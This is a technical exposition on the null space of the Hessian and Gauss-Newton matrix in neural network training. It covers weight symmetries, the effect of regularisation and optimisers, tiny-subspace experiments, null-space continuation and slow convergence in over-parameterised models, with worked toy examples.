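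Many newer models use rotary embedding, which encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates through an angle proportional to the position. A must then commute with all of these rotations. According to *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), the only rotations that remain are those within each pair of coordinates, which leaves 32 for a head of size 64. Stretching a pair of query coordinates and shrinking the matching key coordinates also preserves the output, which adds another 32. The query and key weights of a head therefore contribute 64 null directions instead of 4,096, while the 4,096 from the value and output weights remain. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) reports that Wang and Wang characterised the complete symmetry group of standard transformers, including those with rotary embedding, and checked that its transformations preserve the outputs to machine precision.

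### Which zeros an L2 penalty removes

Many training objectives include an L2 penalty, (μ/2)‖θ‖², which adds μ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. It also moves the minimum to a point where the gradient of L is −μθ instead of zero, so the zeros of H described above no longer all exist at the new minimum. Whether the total Hessian has a zero there depends on the shape of the path of equivalent weights. If L is constant along a path θ(t), the penalised loss has the second derivative

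μ(‖θ′‖² + θ·θ″)

At a critical point of the penalised loss, this is exactly its curvature along θ′.

| Change that leaves L constant | Path of the weights | Eigenvalue with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Logit shift | Straight line | μ |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Hyperbola | 2μ |
| Rotating queries and keys together | Circle | 0 |

Along a straight path, θ″ = 0 and the penalty's second derivative is μ per unit of squared length. For rescaling, θ″ equals the neuron's weights, which are as long as θ′, so it adds another μ for a total of 2μ. The two-parameter network with target 1 and μ = 0.01 has its minimum at a = b ≈ 0.995, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.02, the latter equal to 2μ. A rotation keeps the length of the weights constant, so the penalty does not change along it and the zero eigenvalue remains.

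The penalty therefore removes the zeros caused by logit shifts and rescaling, but only some of those caused by attention. For a head of size 64 without rotary embedding, 2,080 of the 4,096 query and key directions involve stretching and acquire positive curvature. The other 2,016 are rotations and stay exactly null, as long as W_Q and W_K keep independent columns. Deep linear networks also keep their rotational null directions, since an orthogonal matrix can act between any two layers. Giving each weight its own penalty coefficient would generally remove these zeros too, because rotating the weights would then change the penalty.

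With μ = 10⁻⁴ and a largest eigenvalue of 10, the new eigenvalues are only 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁵ times the largest. This is slightly above the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁶, below which gradient descent makes little progress in 100,000 steps. In a run of that length, the penalty therefore begins to affect training along directions that had no curvature without it.

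## Whether training moves in the null space

Zhao and colleagues leave out the zero eigenvalues of G because they assume, without proof, that gradient-based training effectively stays out of the null space of G. For a single step of plain gradient descent, this has a short proof that covers both standard losses. But training takes many steps, the null space changes between them, and the optimiser usually alters the gradient before applying it.

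### The gradient lies in the range of G

The range of G consists of the vectors orthogonal to its null space, so the gradient lies in the range if ∇L·v = 0 for every v with Gv = 0.

Under squared loss, Gv = 0 means that Jᵢv = 0 for every training example. The gradient is the average of Jᵢᵀ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), so

∇L·v = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·(Jᵢv) = 0

Under cross-entropy, Gv = 0 implies that

vᵀGv = (1/N) Σᵢ (Jᵢv)ᵀMᵢ(Jᵢv) = 0

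No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Since all softmax probabilities are positive, Jᵢv is then a multiple of the all-ones vector. The gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is σ minus the one-hot vector of the correct class. The entries of this gradient sum to zero, so its dot product with Jᵢv is zero, and again ∇L·v = 0.

Both arguments apply to each example separately, so a minibatch gradient, which stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes from a few randomly chosen examples, also lies in the range of G for the whole training set. This holds even if some labels are wrong, because neither argument depends on the value of yᵢ.

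The choice of loss matters. The absolute error |f − y| has zero second derivative in f wherever f ≠ y, so G is the zero matrix there and the whole gradient lies in its null space.

If the network is linear in its parameters, J is the same at every point, and so is the null space of G. Gradient steps then never change the weights' component in that null space, as on a fixed quadratic loss. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, describe this in terms of sensitivity to the initial weights. On a quadratic loss, gradient flow for a time t multiplies a small change in the initial weights by e^(−λt) along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, so the change does not shrink if λ is zero.

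### The null space turns as the weights move

In most networks J depends on the weights, so a step orthogonal to the null space at one point can have a component in the null space at the next point. In the two-parameter network abx with target 1, the null direction of G at (a, b) is (a, −b). Gradient flow from (2, 0) starts along the b-axis, orthogonal to the null direction (1, 0). As b grows, the null direction turns, and a begins to change too.

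Because a² − b² stays at 4, the flow ends at about (2.058, 0.486), a displacement of (0.058, 0.486) from the start. The component of this displacement along the null direction is about 12% of its length for the null direction at the start and about 11% for the one at the end. If a had stayed at 2, training would have ended at (2, 0.5), where the nonzero eigenvalue is 4.25 instead of 4.47.

The gradient's orthogonality to the null space gives a conserved quantity, but it does not keep any fixed component of the weights constant. For a ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weights a, orthogonality to the null direction (w, −a) gives w·∇_w L = a·∇_a L, so gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² constant.

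Steps of finite size break the conservation law. In the network abx, one step of size η with error r = ab − y multiplies Q = a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². If the fit becomes exact, r goes to zero and Q stops changing. But if each step uses a target with fresh random noise, r never settles at zero and Q keeps shrinking. With η = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, Q halves roughly every 6,000 steps. The weights drift along the curve of minima towards (1, 1), where the nonzero eigenvalue is smallest, even though each step is orthogonal to the null direction at the point where the step begins.

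### Null directions of the Hessian

The gradient can, however, lie in the null space of the Hessian H. At a = b = 1/√3, the product ab is 1/3, so H has diagonal entries 1/3 and off-diagonal entries −1/3, and it maps (1, 1) to zero. The gradient, (ab − 1)(b, a), is a multiple of (1, 1), so it lies in the null space of H.

On the line a = b, the loss is ½(a² − 1)², and its second derivative changes sign at a = 1/√3. The curvature along the line is zero there because the slope is steepest. Gradient flow from (0.5, 0.5) passes through this point on its way to (1, 1).

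If the loss is constant along a curve, the gradient has no component along it, so the zero eigenvalues that come from logit shifts don't give the gradient a component in the null space of H. That happens only where the loss still slopes in a direction of zero curvature.

### Adam, weight decay and noise

Adam, the most widely used optimiser for neural networks, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This rescales each coordinate separately, so the step generally no longer lies in the range of G.

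In a linear model with two weights and one training input, (2, 1), the gradient always points along (2, 1), and the null direction is (1, −2). Adam's first step divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own size, so the step points along (1, 1). Its component in the null space is about 32% as long as the full step. Later steps point the same way because the factor of two between the coordinates cancels every time. From weights (0, 0) and with target 3, gradient descent converges to (1.2, 0.6), while Adam moves along the diagonal to (1, 1). Both solutions fit the example exactly, and they differ by a null vector.

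Momentum steps along a running average of past gradients. If G is fixed, these steps stay in its range. In a nonlinear network, G changes during training, so an old gradient lies in the range of an earlier G and can have a component in the null space of the current one.

Weight decay subtracts ημθ from the weights at every step, where μ is the penalty coefficient. On a fixed quadratic, this multiplies the null component by 1 − ημ each time. With η = 10⁻³ and μ = 0.1, about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. In the network abx, the penalty makes Q decay as e^(−2μt) under gradient flow, which again leads to equal weights. But weight decay does not move the weights along rotations of queries and keys in attention, because these leave the penalty unchanged.

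The effect of noise depends on how it enters training. Minibatch noise lies in the range of G at the current point, and it moves the weights along a curve of minima only through the indirect mechanism in the label-noise example. Noise added directly to the weights acts in every direction. Nothing pulls the weights back along a null direction, so independent perturbations with standard deviation 10⁻⁴ at each step add up to a spread of 0.1 after a million steps. The same perturbations produce a spread of about 0.0002 along a direction with ηλ = 0.1. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, computes the gradient of a thinned network, whose null space can differ from that of the full network.

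### Gradients that favour the largest eigenvalues

The range of G can have many dimensions, but measured gradients often occupy very few of them. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, 2018) computed the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the top k eigenvectors of H, where k is the number of classes. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with SGD and cross-entropy. The share started small and rose close to 1 early in training. The subspace spanned by these k eigenvectors then changed little, while the span of the next k kept changing.

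For a wider range of settings, they used a measure that needs less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg. If all eigenvalues outside the top k were zero, the squared cosine would be a lower bound on the share of the squared gradient norm in the top subspace, since g·Hg is then at most ‖g_top‖‖Hg‖, where g_top is the part of g along the top k eigenvectors. The cosine was 0.96 or 0.97 for fully connected networks on MNIST, 0.86 with random labels, and 0.89 for a convolutional network trained with Adam. Under the same assumption, a cosine of 0.89 means that at least 79% of the squared gradient norm is in the top subspace. This bound doesn't apply to Adam's steps, which point in a different direction from the gradient.

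Gur-Ari and colleagues also solved a toy model in which the gradient always lies along the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. This follows from the proof above, because the model is linear in its parameters. But the model has only two distinct training examples, so the range of its Hessian has two dimensions. The model therefore does not explain why a real network's gradient should be concentrated in ten directions out of thousands.

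To first order, a small gradient step reduces the loss by η‖g‖². Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that a step along the top Hessian eigenvectors alone should reduce the loss almost as much, and suggested that learning may take place in the tiny subspace those eigenvectors span.

### Training without the top eigenvectors

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a sentiment classification dataset. Once the gradient's projection onto the span of the top k eigenvectors had more than 95% of the gradient's length, they switched to one of two modified methods. Dom-SGD kept only the part of each update in that span, and Bulk-SGD kept only the rest. They recomputed the eigenvectors at every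 step.

Dom-SGD stopped reducing the loss and in the long run slowly increased it. Bulk-SGD trained as well as ordinary SGD, even though it discarded most of each update. The experiments switched from ordinary SGD to these methods when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so the result does not depend on being near a minimum.

Minibatch noise explains much of the gradient's alignment with the top eigenvectors. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full dataset, the alignment vanished almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. They reproduce the effect with the loss ½(1000x² + y²), adding or subtracting 100xy at random at each step, with step size 10⁻⁴. At y = 0.5, the noise moves x by 0.005 per step, while the curvature shrinks x by a tenth. This keeps the size of x around 0.01, where the gradient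 of the average loss is about 10 along x and only 0.5 along y.

At (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), almost entirely along the steep x direction. The x-term contributes only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175, and the noise keeps restoring it. The remaining 0.125 can fall only if y moves, but the y-component is only 5% of the gradient's length.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, turn this into a condition on the step size for quadratic losses. Let cᵢ be the weights' coordinate along eigenvector i, and κᵢ² the variance of the gradient noise along it. An update restricted to a set of eigenvectors lowers the expected loss only if

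η < 2 Σᵢλᵢ²cᵢ² / (Σᵢλᵢ³cᵢ² + Σᵢλᵢκᵢ²)

with the sums over that set. (Their summary of the result has λᵢ⁴ in place of λᵢ³, but expanding the square gives λᵢ³.) In the toy problem at (0.01, 0.5), the limit is about 0.00008 for the steep direction and 0.4 for the flat one. The step size of 0.0001 lies between the two, so steps along x alone raise the expected loss while steps along y alone lower it.

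The alignment can also arise without noise. With full-batch gradient descent and a larger step size of η = 0.1, Song and colleagues saw the largest eigenvalue climb to about 2/η = 20, the point at which steps along its eigenvector begin to overshoot. The gradient then aligned with the top eigenvectors because the weights were oscillating along them. Restricting the updates to these eigenvectors again stopped progress, and removing the updates' components along them again did no harm.

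Momentum and Adam take relatively larger steps outside the top eigenvectors. Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate for each part of the update by comparing it with the matching part of the gradient. These are averages over the first 1,000 steps for the transformer, with full-batch gradients:

| Method | Along the top eigenvectors | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
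| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

The momentum coefficient was 0.9, which multiplies the step by up to ten along directions where the gradient keeps its sign. The measured factor of about eight is consistent with this. The gradient tends to change sign along the steepest directions, so successive contributions to the step cancel.

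### Later tests of the tiny subspace

Several groups have since repeated the main result. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found that updates along the top eigenvectors alone also could not sustain training when several machines take separate steps and then average their weights. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the part of the update along the top eigenvectors after 4,000 steps barely changed the speed of convergence, while rescaling the rest changed it markedly.

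The top eigenvectors still matter for training, though. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) ran Bulk-SGD from the start of training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Bulk-SGD often matched or beat SGD's accuracy, but it frequently diverged early at larger learning rates. A plausible reason is that updates without the steep component cannot correct errors along steep directions.

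Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, re-examined the finding that the top subspace hardly changes. Successive subspaces look alike whenever the weights have barely moved, so Liao and Kyrillidis divided the change in the subspace by how far the weights had moved. By this measure, the top nine eigenvectors, one fewer than the number of classes, spanned a stable subspace in a fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The subspace was unstable by the same measure in a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, though successive subspaces still overlapped almost completely.

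AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks to solve differential equations, including the heat and wave equations. They ranked the eigenvectors of H by their share of the squared gradient instead of by curvature, and kept the fewest that reached a set total. Training in this changing subspace, with a line search to choose the step size, matched training in the full space.

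This is weak evidence that learning needs few directions, because the selection keeps nearly the whole gradient by design. In the toy problem of Song and colleagues, a selection that kept 99% of the squared gradient would leave out the flat direction, which carries only 0.25% of it, and training would stall. AliAhmad and Shukla use line search and keep very close to 100% to avoid this. Their method is still relevant to the null space, because it excludes every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below about 10⁻¹³ times the largest, and training did not suffer.

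### Small curvature and no curvature

Bulk-SGD can succeed without learning in the null space, because the bulk subspace of Song and colleagues contains everything outside the top k eigenvectors, including all the directions with small positive curvature. If those k eigenvectors are also eigenvectors of G, then removing them from a gradient in the range of G leaves a vector that is still in the range. Papyan found that the outliers of H come from G, which makes this a reasonable approximation. Under this approximation, Bulk-SGD learns along the weakly curved part of the range.

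Belrose and Scherlis tested movement in the null space more directly. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 4,810 parameters on small images of digits, then differentiated the whole training run to get the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, and the corresponding directions were nearly the same before and after training. Changing the initial weights along one of these directions therefore changed the final weights by almost the same amount in the same direction, as it would along a null direction of a fixed quadratic loss. Training amplified changes along about 500 other directions, which stable gradient descent on a convex loss cannot do, and shrank them along about 750.

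Changing the trained weights along the 3,000 directions barely affected predictions for test images, but on images of white noise it had about as much effect as a change along other directions. Belrose and Scherlis compared these directions with the approximate null space of the network's Jacobian at a random starting point, using log-probabilities as outputs. On the digits, this Jacobian had 597 extremely small singular values, and their directions overlapped strongly with the 3,000. On white noise it had only 65, which is the number of logit shifts in a network with 64 hidden units and an output bias. The other 532 must come from the digit images.

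They also call the 3,000 directions the bulk, but with a different meaning. Training restricted to this subspace failed, whereas training restricted to its complement did about as well as ordinary training. This supports the claim of Zhao and colleagues for a small network trained by SGD with momentum. Since 3,000 is about five times 597, the result also suggests that training leaves the weights unchanged along many directions because the curvature there is too small to matter within 25 passes through the data.

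### Moving through the null space on purpose

If training does not explore the null space, the networks it could have reached there remain unseen. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, set out to find them. Their method starts from a trained network θ₀, which they call the anchor, and a set of probe inputs. It defines a new loss, half the average squared difference between the outputs of the current network and those of the anchor. At θ₀ this loss is zero and its Hessian equals its Gauss-Newton matrix. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

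1. Find the eigenvectors of G whose eigenvalues are below a chosen fraction of the largest. An iterative solver does this with products Gv, without building the matrix.
2. Take a step in a direction within their span.
3. Take several gradient steps on the new loss to undo the change in the outputs.
4. If the loss exceeds a ceiling, reject the move, shrink the step size and recompute the eigenvectors. Otherwise accept it, and recompute them at intervals.

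Because the new loss is a squared loss, its gradient lies in the range of G at the current point. The correction in step 3 therefore pulls the network back towards matching outputs without pulling it back along the null space, so it does not simply reverse step 2.

The user can also steer the walk towards a goal, such as making internal activity differ from the anchor's. The method computes the goal's gradient and divides its component along each eigenvector by 1 + λ/μ, where λ is the eigenvalue and μ is the threshold. This barely changes components along directions with curvature far below μ and nearly removes those along directions with curvature far above it.

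Matching the outputs works better than holding the original training loss constant, because training stops before the gradient reaches zero. Part of the remaining gradient can lie in the null space of H, as in the network abx at a = b = 1/√3. In a test with four recurrent networks, a walk that used the training loss and its Hessian raised that loss roughly tenfold in 300 steps along the worst direction. The walk that matched outputs kept the loss within 10% of its starting value.

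The threshold decides how large the "null space" is. For recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters, Huang and colleagues computed the full spectrum:

| Threshold, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Median number of directions below it | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% |

The eigenvalues fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between zero and nonzero values. Some are exactly zero because the network adds two bias vectors of 64 entries each, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the output. Most directions below the looser thresholds have small positive curvature. At a threshold of 10⁻³, a step of length 1 can raise the new loss by 0.0054, about half the ceiling of 0.01, so the corrections and the loss ceiling are essential.

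The recurrent networks had 64 tanh units and had to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three channels. The anchors stored each of the eight possible memories as a fixed point, a state that stays constant when the input stops. During an unsteered walk with the threshold at 10⁻³, these fixed points disappeared, and each memory became a region in which the activity kept drifting without changing the output. All the networks Huang and colleagues compared still had accuracy above 0.999.

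Steered walks produced larger internal differences while moving the weights less. The resulting networks behaved differently from the anchor on unusual inputs. One was less able to recover from disturbances to its activity, and another gradually lost its memories during long periods without input.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used 512 probe images and a threshold of 10⁻⁷, and steered the network away from the anchor's internal representations. The weights changed by 1.3% in norm. By a standard similarity score, the final representations were less similar to the anchor's than an untrained transformer's were, but accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Random noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount left the similarity score above 0.98, so damage to the network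 does not explain the change in representations.

The walk has much of this freedom because the probe set is small. With 512 images and 1,000 outputs, G has rank at most 512,000, so at least 97% of the parameter directions are exactly null for these images, though they may matter for others. A similar walk that used a different similarity score preserved accuracy on unseen images better when the probe set was larger. Still, the endpoints of the main walks agreed with the anchor on unseen images about as often as, or more often than, networks that repeated the anchor's final training stage with a different random seed.

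Huang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would undo the walk by resuming SGD on the memory task for 8,000 steps from the steered endpoints of the recurrent networks. The loss fell, but the weights moved only a short distance and came no closer to the anchor. The internal differences created by the walk remained.

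## How a null space changes the speed of convergence

Some null directions at a minimum are flat, like the tangent to the curve ab = 1 in the two-parameter network abx, and these don't slow gradient descent near the minimum. Along other null directions the loss rises, as it does for θ⁴, and gradient descent can then converge as a power law instead of exponentially.

### When every null direction is flat

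Suppose that the minima form a smooth surface, and that the null space of H at each of them consists exactly of the directions tangent to the surface. Take a point θ near the surface, and let v be the displacement from the nearest minimum to θ. Since v is perpendicular to the surface, it has no component in the null space. To leading order, the gradient at θ is Hv, and the loss exceeds its minimum value L* by ½vᵀHv. Let cᵢ be the coordinates of v along the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues λᵢ, and let μ be the smallest of these eigenvalues. Then

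‖∇L‖² ≈ Σᵢ λᵢ²cᵢ² ≥ μ Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ² ≈ 2μ(L − L*)

The inequality between the two ends is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. To get a rate from it, suppose that no eigenvalue of H exceeds β in the region that training crosses. A gradient step of size 1/β then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), so

L(new) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/β)(L(old) − L*)

The gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, which optimisation researchers call linear convergence. Unlike the classical bound in terms of κ, this argument concerns only the loss, so it holds whichever minimum the weights approach.

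Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, compare PL with three other conditions from the literature. Each has a constant μ > 0 and has to hold near a minimum:

- PL: ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L*).
- Error bound: the gradient is at least μ times as long as the distance to the nearest minimum.
- Quadratic growth: the loss exceeds L* by at least μ/2 times the square of that distance.
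- Morse–Bott: the minima form a smooth surface, and at each of them the second derivative of the loss is at least μ in every perpendicular direction.

They prove that for a loss with continuous second derivatives, each condition implies the other three, at worst with a slightly smaller μ and in a smaller neighbourhood. PL says nothing about the shape of the set of minima, yet it forces this set to be smooth. If the minima cross, PL must fail at the crossing. (Continuity of the second derivatives is essential, since Rebjock and Boumal also show a less smooth function that satisfies PL although its minima form a cross.)

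The Morse–Bott form is often the easiest to check. It holds for a network that fits its data exactly under squared loss if J has the same rank at all weights near the zero-loss set. Unlike Cooper's theorem on zero-loss surfaces, this condition doesn't require the rank to be NK.

The same equivalence helps in analyzing momentum methods. Rebjock and Boumal cite a 2023 proof by Yue and colleagues that no accelerated method improves on gradient descent for the class of functions that satisfy PL everywhere. The situation is better close to the minima, where *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions* (2026) uses the Morse–Bott form to derive a linear rate for Nesterov's method, a variant of gradient descent with momentum.

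### Wide networks from the start of training

The argument so far needs the weights to be close to a minimum already. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, obtain PL without that assumption. Collect the NK errors under squared loss in a vector r. The gradient is Jᵀr/N, so

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr/N² ≥ 2(λₘᵢₙ/N) L

where λₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJᵀ. This holds at any weights, with no approximation. If the kernel is invertible, λₘᵢₙ/N is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of G. The p − NK zero eigenvalues that G owes to the shortage of data have no counterpart in the kernel, so they don't affect the rate.

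Liu and colleagues then show that the inequality only has to hold in a ball around the starting point. The length of a gradient step is proportional to the size of the errors, and the errors shrink geometrically, so the whole path has finite length. If the ball's radius is at least that length, gradient descent converges to a set of weights in the ball with zero loss.

For wide networks with random starting weights, the kernel is invertible at the start unless the training data are degenerate. The second derivatives of the outputs shrink as the width grows, so the kernel hardly changes within the ball. For L hidden layers, the width that the proof requires grows like the radius of the ball to the power 6L + 2, so with two hidden layers, doubling the radius multiplies the required width by about 16,000. The theorem explains how training can converge quickly in a non-convex problem, but it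 does not apply to networks of ordinary width.

The loss is non-convex even next to the minima. In the two-parameter network with target 1, the determinant of H is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative whenever ab exceeds 1. Every minimum therefore has points with negative curvature arbitrarily close to it, and PL still holds at those points.

A more serious limitation is that the bound gives no rate when NK exceeds p, because the tangent kernel then has a zero eigenvalue. Liu and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which requires PL only where the loss is above some level ε. Gradient descent then reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). They conjecture, but do not prove, that many large models behave this way until training stops.

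### Position along the set of minima

Both μ and β depend on the minimum that training approaches. In the network abx with target 1, the only nonzero eigenvalue at a minimum is a² + b². Near that minimum, a step of size η multiplies the error ab − 1 by about 1 − η(a² + b²), so training is stable only if η is below 2/(a² + b²).

| Minimum (a, b) | Nonzero eigenvalue | Largest stable step size | Error factor per step at η = 0.1 |
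|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| (2, 1/2) | 4.25 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| (3, 1/3) | 9.11 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| (4, 1/4) | 16.06 | 0.12 | −0.61 |
| (5, 1/5) | 25.04 | 0.08 | −1.50 |

All five minima compute the same function and have a null space of dimension 1. With a step size of 0.1, the error near (3, 1/3) almost vanishes in one step. Near (4, 1/4) it changes sign at every step but still shrinks, and near (5, 1/5) it grows by half at each step.

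Gradient descent can still converge after growth of this kind. With η = 0.2, the limit on the nonzero eigenvalue is 10. Gradient descent from (3.5, 0.3) starts near minima where the eigenvalue is about 12, with an error of 0.05. The error alternates in sign and grows to about 2 in size after eleven steps. But each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is now the error ab − 1, so large errors move the weights towards flatter minima. They settle at about (2.59, 0.39), where the eigenvalue is 6.9.

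### Null directions along which the loss rises

If the target is y instead of 1, the minima lie on ab = y, and the nonzero eigenvalue a² + b² can be as small as 2|y|. For y = 0.01 and η = 0.1, each step near the flattest minimum multiplies the error by 0.998, so convergence is still linear but slow.

At y = 0 the loss is ½(ab)², whose minima are the two coordinate axes, and H is zero at the origin, where they cross. Suppose gradient flow starts at a = b. The gradient is (ab², a²b), so the two weights stay equal and da/dt = −a³. It follows that 1/a² grows at the constant rate 2, and

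a(t) = 1/√(2t + 1/a₀²)

where a₀ is the starting value. Whatever a₀ was, a approaches 1/√(2t) and the loss approaches 1/(8t²). Shrinking a from 1 to 0.01 takes a time of about 5,000, or 50,000 steps of size 0.1. Under linear convergence, each tenfold reduction of the loss takes about the same number of steps. Here each one multiplies the total training time by 3.2. PL fails because ‖∇L‖²/(2L) equals a² + b², which goes to zero along the path, so no fixed μ will do.

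The slowdown depends on the starting point. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², so it reaches the origin, where the axes cross, only if it starts with |a| = |b|. Otherwise it ends elsewhere on one of the axes, where the nonzero eigenvalue is |a² − b²|, and convergence is eventually linear. For example, the flow from (1, 0.9) ends at about (0.44, 0), where the eigenvalue is 0.19.

Larger networks can also have points where the loss rises with the fourth power of distance along a null direction, as happens when two tanh units are fitted to a function that needs only one. If a smaller network fits the target only approximately, the curvature in such a direction is typically small instead of zero. The loss then falls as a power of time while the quartic term dominates, and exponentially but slowly once the quadratic term dominates.

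Cross-entropy can also lead to a power law, for a different reason. For a single example with output θ and loss log(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient is about as large as the loss once the loss is small. The squared gradient is then far smaller than the loss, so the PL inequality fails and the loss under gradient flow decays as about 1/t. The curvature stays positive along the path but shrinks toward zero as θ grows, because the loss approaches its minimum only as θ goes to infinity.

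### Matrix factorisation with too many factors

Matrix sensing is the task of recovering a d × d symmetric matrix X* of low rank r from n linear measurements. A common method is to write the estimate as FFᵀ, where F is a d × k matrix, and run gradient descent on the squared error. Since r is usually unknown, practitioners choose k larger than they expect r to be.

In *On the computational and statistical complexity of over-parameterized matrix sensing*, Zhuo, Kwon and colleagues (2021) simulated matrix sensing without noise for d = 20, n = 200 and a true rank of 3, with nonzero eigenvalues 1, 0.9 and 0.8. When the fitted rank k was 3, gradient descent converged linearly to machine precision. With k = 4, it began at a similar pace and then slowed to a sublinear rate.

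The null space of H explains the difference. With k = 3, F has 60 entries, and H has a null space of dimension 3 at the minimum. These directions are all flat because they rotate the columns of F, which leaves FFᵀ unchanged. With k = 4, F has 80 entries and the null space has dimension 23. Six of these dimensions are flat. The other 17 let the extra column grow outside the column space of X*, which raises the loss at fourth order.

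Zhuo and colleagues isolate the superfluous part of F, which they call T. With unlimited measurements, once the other errors have vanished, T is updated by T ← T − ηTTᵀT. When T is a single number, this is a discrete version of the equation da/dt = −a³ from the previous example. At their step size of 0.1, T still contributes an error of about 0.005 to FFᵀ after 1,000 steps. With k = 3, however, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 0.8, so the error falls by 8% per step and reaches 10⁻¹⁶ of its original size in about 440 steps.

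Their theorem also covers noisy measurements. Gradient descent still reaches nearly the smallest error that the noise allows, but the number of steps is inversely proportional to that error. When the rank is known, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the inverse error. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (2023) proves that gradient descent from small random weights cannot avoid this slowdown, because its error after T steps is at least of order 1/T², the same power as for ½(ab)². The symmetric form FFᵀ uses each weight twice, which corresponds to tying a to b and so rules out the unequal starts that could speed up convergence.

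### Restoring the linear rate

Near the crossing, the gradient shrinks faster than the weights do, so gradient descent with a fixed step size makes less and less progress. To compensate, Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang multiply the gradient on the right by (FᵀF + δI)⁻¹ (*Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, 2025). The matrix FᵀF + δI is only k × k, so inverting it takes little compute, and the small damping constant δ keeps it invertible.

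Their example has a true matrix with a single nonzero entry, 1, and the estimate F = diag(1, ξ). The loss is ξ⁴ and the gradient with respect to ξ is 4ξ³. (The paper's formulas lose a factor of 4 here, which does not affect the argument.) Gradient descent with step size η replaces ξ by ξ(1 − 4ηξ²), and the factor approaches 1 as ξ shrinks. Zhang and colleagues set δ to the square root of the loss, which is ξ². The preconditioner then divides the gradient by 2ξ², and the step becomes

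ξ ← ξ(1 − 2η)

which is linear convergence at any distance from the minimum. An earlier method without δ also works in this example, but in general it becomes erratic. When the superfluous columns are much smaller than the remaining error, the inverse amplifies the step too much. In a test with 4 × 4 matrices of rank 2 and k = 4, only the version with δ converged linearly. The theory needs δ to stay within a constant factor of the current error, so with noisy data one has to estimate the noise first.

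In *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth* (2024), Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang change only the step size. They prove that a smooth loss with fourth-order growth has a "ravine", a smooth surface through the minimum away from which the loss grows at least quadratically. Their algorithm takes many short gradient steps, which bring the weights close to the ravine, and then one long step of size (L − L*)/‖∇L‖². On the line a = b of the loss ½(ab)², this size is 1/(4a²), so the long step multiplies a by exactly 3/4, however small a is. The short steps are necessary because the long step would be unstable in any steep direction where the weights still had an error. The method also requires the minimum value L*, which is known for a network that can fit its data exactly but not in general. *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive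 gradient descent* (2026) treats the convex case.

### The learning coefficient

H is zero at θ = 0 for θ⁴, θ⁶ and a constant, so statisticians use another measure of degeneracy. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, considers the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks like ε^c, up to logarithmic factors, and c is called the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for θ², 1/4 for θ⁴ and 1/6 for θ⁶. An ordinary minimum with an invertible Hessian has c = p/2, which leads to the penalty of (p/2) log N in the Bayesian information criterion. For singular models, Watanabe's theory replaces p/2 with c.

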